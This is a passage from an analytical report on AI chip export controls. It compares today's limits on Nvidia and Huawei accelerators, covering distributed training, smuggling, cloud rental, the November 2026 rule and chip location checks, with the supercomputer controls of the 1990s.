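2. It calculates how far its parameters have moved and sends that difference to the other islands.
3. The islands average the differences, update the shared model and start again.

If the islands exchange data every 100 steps instead of every step, they calculate for 100 times as long per exchange, so the ratio *r* in the efficiency formula for PC clusters is 100 times as high.

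The gradient exchange in the earlier example shows how much this helps. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* puts internet links at 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre. Pluralis promotes decentralised training, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

| Steps between exchanges | Links 100 times slower | Links 1,000 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1% |
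| 100 | 92% | 55% |
| 500 | 98% | 86% |

Less frequent exchanges almost eliminate the waiting, but they may make each step less useful because the copies drift apart and their changes can conflict when averaged. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes DiLoCo's final results as comparable to those of ordinary data parallelism and looks for better ways to combine the copies.

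The method also does not change tensor parallelism. In the example, every island still needs at least eight chips, joined by fast links, to hold and train a full copy of the model. DiLoCo therefore cannot build a cluster from thousands of scattered, weak chips, though it can link several good clusters.

The company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a language model, on chips in several countries. For INTELLECT-2, it distributed reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing answers is easy to divide because each chip can work independently.

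More recent research is about making such training practical. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) addresses failures during long runs, and *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026) covers the long-distance fibre that connected data centres would need.

The largest developers are interested in training across distant sites mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes networks of small participants from a company that splits a ten-gigawatt run among ten of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run of that size over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that companies will first expand single sites to several gigawatts. If so, developers still prefer to avoid training over long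 distances.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, even at a single site, data movement would begin to limit training runs larger than about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. That is more than 5,000 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's run, but the limit would probably be lower with weaker chips, because developers would have to split the same work into more pieces.

### Answering questions instead of training

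Running a finished model, known as inference, is easier to divide. A company can run many copies of the model, each serving different users, and the copies don't need to communicate. Twice as many groups of weak chips can serve about twice as many users.

A large model may still need several chips for each copy, and the links between them limit how quickly a user gets an answer. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a model like V3 could in theory give each user at most 67 tokens per second over connections of 50 gigabytes per second, and at most about 1,200 over the 900-gigabyte-per-second connections in an Nvidia rack. Even 67 tokens per second is faster than anyone reads, but the difference matters for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

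Tests on the CloudMatrix 384 show how well weaker chips can do this work. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same design as V3, and compared their results with DeepSeek's published figures for H800s.

| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910C | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a user's text | 6,688 | 4,026 |
| Writing the answer | 1,943 | 1,850 |

The comparison probably favours Huawei, because its engineers tuned their own system and the two companies tested under different conditions. The results also depend on how long users will wait for each token. The Ascends generated 1,943 tokens per second when each user received a new token at least every 50 milliseconds, but only 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds.

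Weaker chips are also at less of a disadvantage in inference than in training, because generating answers depends heavily on memory bandwidth, while training depends more on arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide equal memory bandwidth per dollar.

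China's larger domestic clusters could therefore be useful for inference even if they are awkward for training. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a report in the state-owned Global Times, describes the Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI processors. According to Li, it could meet 5 to 10 per cent of the country's demand for tokens if it were used only for inference.

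Training and inference are also becoming harder to separate. Zhao and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning requires a model to generate large numbers of sample answers quickly. A developer could run this part of training on weaker chips and reserve the stronger ones for updating the model.

### Chips, electricity, engineers and breakdowns

The most visible drawback of weaker chips is that buyers need more of them, and for buyers of Huawei's chips that number is rising. Matching one Blackwell in 16-bit arithmetic took about three Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI calculates that matching a B300 in 4-bit arithmetic takes almost seven of the newer Ascend 950s, and expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027.

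Power use is easiest to compare per "H100-equivalent", the amount of hardware with the same theoretical speed as one H100. Based on Shilov's power figures, the Nvidia rack draws about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and the CloudMatrix about 1.8.

A working data centre gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, mostly or entirely from Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. The chips use 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The power figure excludes cooling and the H100 comparison uses peak speed, so each useful operation takes more electricity than these figures suggest.

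Engineering time is harder to measure. DeepSeek's work on the H800 involved a new training schedule, custom network code and changes to the model, even though Nvidia's software was mature. Huawei's software is not mature, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips.

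The engineering work should shrink with practice, because engineers can reuse earlier solutions. Builders of early PC clusters could use free versions of MPI, and DeepSeek has similarly released some of its communication software for anyone to use. Chinese hardware also shows signs of progress. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a report by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors.

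Large systems also break down more often, as PC clusters did. Suppose each chip, together with its share of cables and switches, fails once in five years, and each failure stops the whole system for 15 minutes. A system of 10,000 strong chips would stop every 4.4 hours and lose about 6 per cent of its time. If a buyer needed 32,000 weaker chips for the same work, the system would stop every 1.4 hours and lose 18 per cent. Spare chips and faster restarts would reduce both losses.

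Optical links add to the problem. Xu acknowledged that existing optical cables were not reliable enough for systems of this size. He said that Huawei had redesigned the components, made the links 100 times more reliable, and enabled them to detect a fault and switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds. Huawei has not published failure rates from a long training run, which would show how well this works.

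Zhao and colleagues warn that some errors do not stop the system: a chip can occasionally produce a wrong number without triggering an alarm, and the error can then spread through the model. DeepSeek reported that V3's training never went so wrong that it had to return the model to an earlier state. That is reassuring about its methods, but V3 was trained on 2,048 chips, and the largest clusters have tens of thousands.

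### Who can afford it

Electricity for the Horinger site costs little each year compared with building and equipping it. If the equipment runs constantly at 170 megawatts, it uses about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of 8 cents each, that is $120 million, or about 2 per cent of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates the site cost. Hardware as efficient as the Nvidia rack would save roughly $75 million a year.

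A rich company could pay that difference almost anywhere, but it cannot always get a connection to enough power. China has a real advantage in supplying it. Patel and colleagues write that since 2011 the country has added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has, and they do not consider power a limit on Chinese AI. Yew and Wen (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026) also see the growing electricity supply as a way for China to narrow the gap.

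Large Chinese companies and state computing centres can therefore afford the extra power, floor space and engineers, although experienced engineers may be scarce. A smaller developer would find this harder because it would have to spread the cost of adapting its software over far fewer chips.

Cheap power helps only if there are enough chips to use it. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres but has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

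## Field evidence: are AI chips easier to control than 1990s computers?

By the standards of 1995, AI chips are harder to control than the servers that Goodman and colleagues considered uncontrollable, because they are smaller and manufacturers sell far more of them. But a buyer who wants to train a leading AI model needs a huge number of chips, and only a few companies can make good ones. Analysts disagree mainly about how far those two facts make up for the chips' small size and high sales volume.

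### Military need and foreign capability

The first premise in 1995 was that important military problems require fast computers. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Chan stated that Chinese military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. This claim is less specific than the studies of the 1990s, which listed military applications and the computers that ran them.

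*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the real target of the controls is advanced AI, which takes enormous computing power to develop. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and by 2030 a leading model might take millions. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that training runs grew from two chips in 2012 to hundreds of thousands in 2025.

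In 1995, the computing power an application needed tended to fall as software improved. The computing power needed for a leading AI model, by contrast, is rising because developers keep training bigger models. The premise of military need is therefore strong if security depends on having one of the world's best models. It is weaker for a program that recognises targets in drone images, which may need only a small model and a few chips.

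The second premise, foreign capability, is much easier to establish than it was in 1998, when the Stanford researchers asked American officials about it and got few answers. Anyone can now test Chinese models. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimated in November 2026 that American labs were six to nine months ahead and that the United States had about seven times as much computing capacity as China. RAND expected Chinese models to catch up in 2025, which was too early, but a country less than a year behind can clearly use the chips.

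### The six factors

The third premise, feasibility of control, depended on six factors, most of which make AI chips hard to control. One person can carry an H100, and a server with eight of them weighs about 130 kilograms. Newer products such as Nvidia's GB200 rack are bulkier; the rack weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling.

AI chips have a low entry price. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply about $25,000 per H100, or $200,000 for an eight-chip server. Both prices are well under the $500,000 at which, according to the controllability studies, a market became large, even before adjusting for thirty years of inflation.

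AI chips are sold in far larger numbers than any the studies considered. Computer makers told Goodman and colleagues that they would lose track of a model once it reached somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, the leading designers sold chips equivalent to 20 million H100s between 2022 and 2025.

Nvidia also sells much of its hardware through server makers and cloud companies, so it does not always know where its chips are. Epoch AI cites a press investigation of a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, though Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI acknowledges that possibly none of the roughly 50,000 missing chips went to China, but being unable to account for that many at one customer is still a much bigger tracking problem than Silicon Graphics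 had with its servers.

AI chips stay useful for longer than 1990s computers did, so ageing hardware undermines controls for longer. The first H100s, which went on sale in 2022, are still useful at an age when many owners in the 1990s replaced their machines. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours strict controls, estimates that a training cluster built from Nvidia's previous generation of chips could match one built from its Blackwell chips at 50 per cent extra cost, a premium few people in 1998 would have paid to use a computer from 1994.

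The last factor is scalability. A Silicon Graphics Challenge could hold no more than 36 processors, while the owner of an AI cluster can keep adding servers until power or network capacity runs out.

An AI chip also comes close to the National Academies' 1991 definition of a commodity. Taken one at a time, these chips are uncontrollable.

### Ten computers or a hundred thousand chips

The best argument for control is that a few chips are not enough for a large training run. In 1998 Reinsch thought that ten computers or fewer would meet many of China's weapons needs. Ten servers today hold 80 AI chips, but DeepSeek needed 2,048 to train V3, and American companies were already building much larger clusters. The government can therefore lose track of many chips and still keep a rival from matching the largest training runs.

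The other argument is that the supply of AI chips has more bottlenecks. In the 1990s many companies could make a fast enough processor, and controls on finished computers did not cover the factories. Today one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading American-designed AI chips. Three companies, two Korean and one American, dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography tools, which print the circuits. The United States and its allies restrict China's access to all three, so China cannot easily replace the chips it is refused.

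Several groups have estimated what this does to Huawei, China's main AI chip designer.

- CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, puts Huawei's output of computing power at 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.
- Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia, which is also 4 per cent.
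- Feith, in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, cites figures from the Institute for Progress of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei in 2026 and 6.89 million for the United States. That is about 1 to 2 per cent.

The estimates differ partly because they use different denominators, but they agree that the gap is very large.

Memory is the tightest constraint for now. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then Nvidia should also get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte, so its total output would be about 100 times Huawei's (11 × 9). Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, giving it 11 times as much in total, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

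Chan attributes the gap to a shortage of capital as well as to controls. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China would probably have less computing power than the United States even if Nvidia could sell there freely.

The American government can also undo much of the effect by granting licences. CFR estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Exports have not reached that scale so far. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China when it decided to use some of its production capacity for newer chips instead.

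AI chips also differ from PCs in having no mass consumer market, except for the gaming cards Nvidia sells to the public. Besides lacking fast links, these cards have little memory. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so holding them takes nine H100s with 80 gigabytes each or 28 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. Gaming cards are good enough for running and researching small models but poorly suited to training a large one.

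### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. The table compares this total with estimates for particular sources. The Huawei estimate is the number of Ascend 910Cs the company had sold by March 2026 (907,000) multiplied by 0.76, the H100 equivalent that Cottier and Bye assign to each chip.

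| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All AI computing power in China | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |
| Huawei 910Cs sold by March 2026 | 690,000 | – |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| H20s imported before the April 2025 restriction | 220,000 | – |
| Huawei's Horinger site, November 2026 | 81,000 | 36,000–141,000 |
| Worldwide sales by leading designers, 2022–2025 | 20 million | – |

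The total is less certain than it looks. ChinaTalk also estimated the number of chips from how much AI Chinese companies train and run, and again got 2.8 million. But that estimate starts from a minimum of 558,000 chips and assumes that the whole stock is busy only 20 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent, the answer would be 1.4 million.

The smuggling estimate is even rougher. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for about 90% of that. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI then had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and its central guess was about a quarter. An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) was 140,000 chips for 2024, and a later one by a ChinaTalk analyst was 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. The three estimates are broadly consistent but not independent, because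 the analyst built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

If the central estimates are right, by 2025 poor enforcement had weakened the per-chip limit more than clustering had. Chinese companies bought H20s, which were designed to stay below the limit, with a combined speed equal to that of 220,000 H100s. They obtained three times as much computing power from chips above the limit that reached China illegally. This comparison uses peak arithmetic speed, which undervalues the H20's memory bandwidth, and leaves out the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold legally before October 2023.

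These quantities are large compared with a single developer's needs. The smuggled chips could have supplied more than 300 clusters the size of the one used to train DeepSeek-V3, but Epoch AI estimates that they make up only about 3 per cent of the world total.

### Chinese chips in use

Chinese production is the clearest case of foreign availability, the test that GAO applied in 1998. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024, while Huawei produced about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Huawei has since become a much larger supplier. Tom's Hardware reports that Hygon, MetaX and other Chinese companies also shipped sizeable quantities while Nvidia was mostly shut out of the market.

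Cottier and Bye estimated how many of these chips are at one site, Horinger. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and worked out how many chips would fill them. They put the total at 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs in three working buildings, with a fourth due to open by December. The estimate has a wide range because the method is indirect. They also assumed that Huawei filled the buildings with the chips it was selling at the time.

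Even the low end of the range, 36,000 H100-equivalents, is 17 times the size of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. The United States can no longer keep China from having that much computing power in one place. But Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, until at least 2028.

Theoretical speed also overstates what Chinese developers can do with Huawei's chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in 2025 that the chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model and that DeepSeek still used Western hardware to generate most of its output. Epoch AI's account of DeepSeek's failed attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips agrees, though both reports may rely on the same sources.

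China's position seems to be improving. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips that run popular models and are beginning to power training. Tech Buzz China discusses which stages of training DeepSeek's later V4 model may have used Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware finds real competition for Nvidia in inference but not in training, where many Chinese companies still want Nvidia chips. In GAO's terms, then, China has foreign availability in quality for running models but not yet for training the largest ones, and it lacks the quantity for either.

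### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

A company can rent chips abroad instead of importing them. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025, about 9 million are in data centres whose owners rent them out. As of May 2026, American rules set no limit on how much a Chinese customer could rent. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese firms, so the government had no good figure. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts the amount at a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure would equal ChinaTalk's estimate of the total in China.

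The controls of the 1990s barely addressed remote use of computers because few buyers could have run a weapons program over the internet of the time. By May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was reminding exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world (BIS 2026). The requirement covered chips a Chinese company owned, but not ones it rented from someone else.

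The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers renting. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster, operators already providing Chinese companies with more than the threshold of 12 million TPP have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

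The counting method is the important part for the clustering problem, because officials add up the computing power at "linked data centers", which are sites that share work and data over a network. Under the 1990s rules, exporters did not even add up the computers in one office. The new approach covers the kind of long-distance training that DiLoCo makes possible, without requiring officials to predict which applications will run well on slow links. However, it depends on what the exporter knows about the customer, and Morrison Foerster expects companies to question both the threshold and the counting method during the comment period.

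It is too early to measure the rule's effect. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote on 29 November that the American lead had grown from between three and six months to nine, and that Chinese labs were simultaneously losing access to smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models. But the rule was then only ten days old, and Wang had already put the lead at six to nine months before it took effect, so the rule can't be what lengthened the lead. If all three restrictions hold, it will also be hard to tell which one matters most.

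### Location checks

In 2000 GAO recorded a proposal to tag exported computers so that they would report back to the United States. Congress is now considering a version for AI chips. Sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. That text would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them.

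Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements and location signals. Location signals, or pings, are the most demanding option. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but its owner cannot make the signal travel faster.

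The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not confirm this, and there is no written record of it. But Foster's account is believable because timing a signed message is an established technique. It is harder to protect the signing key from an owner who has the chip and plenty of time.

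Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could satisfy the law with inspections alone, and that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, since a company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Inspections are at least more efficient than in 1998, because one visit to a data centre can now cover tens of thousands of chips.

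The loophole of 2000, untagged PCs, matters less when so few companies design the chips, because each company could build the feature into every new chip. This would not cover Huawei's chips, and older Nvidia chips could get the feature only if their existing hardware allows a software update. A location check also can't show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass even if its owner rented it to a company in Beijing. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's CSET, assesses location checks as a tool for enforcing export controls, a narrower goal than controlling access to computing.

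The bill is one of three on chip security that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a set of chip measures. Congress had not yet settled the final text.

### Falling compute needs

Better algorithms let developers train a model of a given quality with less computing power. Chan describes how Chinese labs, short of chips, have focused on such methods. DeepSeek's work on V3 is the best-documented example.

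Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 100,000 H100s in 2026 would take 50,000 in 2027, which is within Horinger's estimated capacity, and 12,500 in 2029. Export controls on hardware could then delay a particular ability but not prevent it, just as the performance of uncontrollable computers in the 1995 study eventually exceeded the needs of every application whose requirements stayed fixed.

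The same assumption gives a rough estimate of the delay. If China has a seventh of America's computing power, it would have to wait about 2.8 years for the requirement to fall by a factor of seven, at one halving a year. The actual lag is six to nine months. Either requirements fall much faster than this, or a country's total computing power is a poor guide to which models it can train. The second explanation is at least partly true, because American companies use much of their capacity to serve customers, and Chinese labs have learned from published methods and the outputs of American models.

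Better algorithms help the leaders too. An American lab that learns to train a model with half the computing can use the computing it saves to train a bigger one. Falling computing requirements therefore weaken the case for controls more when the aim is to deny others a fixed ability, such as designing a particular weapon, than when the aim is to stay ahead.

### Comparing the two periods

Writers on AI chips seldom discuss the computer controls of the 1990s in detail. CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), published before the current chip limits, covers them in one sentence, which states that computer makers in China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan gained market share while export controls constrained American firms. The paper treats this as a warning that controls help foreign competitors.

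GAO's 1998 survey of foreign suppliers does not support CNAS's account as it applies to the tier 3 countries, which mattered most. CNAS may be right about other markets or later years, but it gives no figures.

The warning fits AI chips better. Huawei and its Chinese rivals gained a large share of their home market while Nvidia could not sell its best products there. They have had less success elsewhere. Huawei delayed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet Chinese demand, Shilov reported in 2026. The competitors that controls helped to create so far threaten Nvidia's sales in China, where the American government did not want Nvidia to sell its best chips anyway.

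The controllable range is also comparable in width to that of the 1990s. In 1995 the fastest computers on the market had about 24 times the rating of the best uncontrollable one. Today Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. The earlier range lasted only a few years because the PCs and network cards that closed it were sold everywhere, and American companies were glad to supply them. To close today's range, China would need far more chips than its own factories can make, or continued access to American ones.
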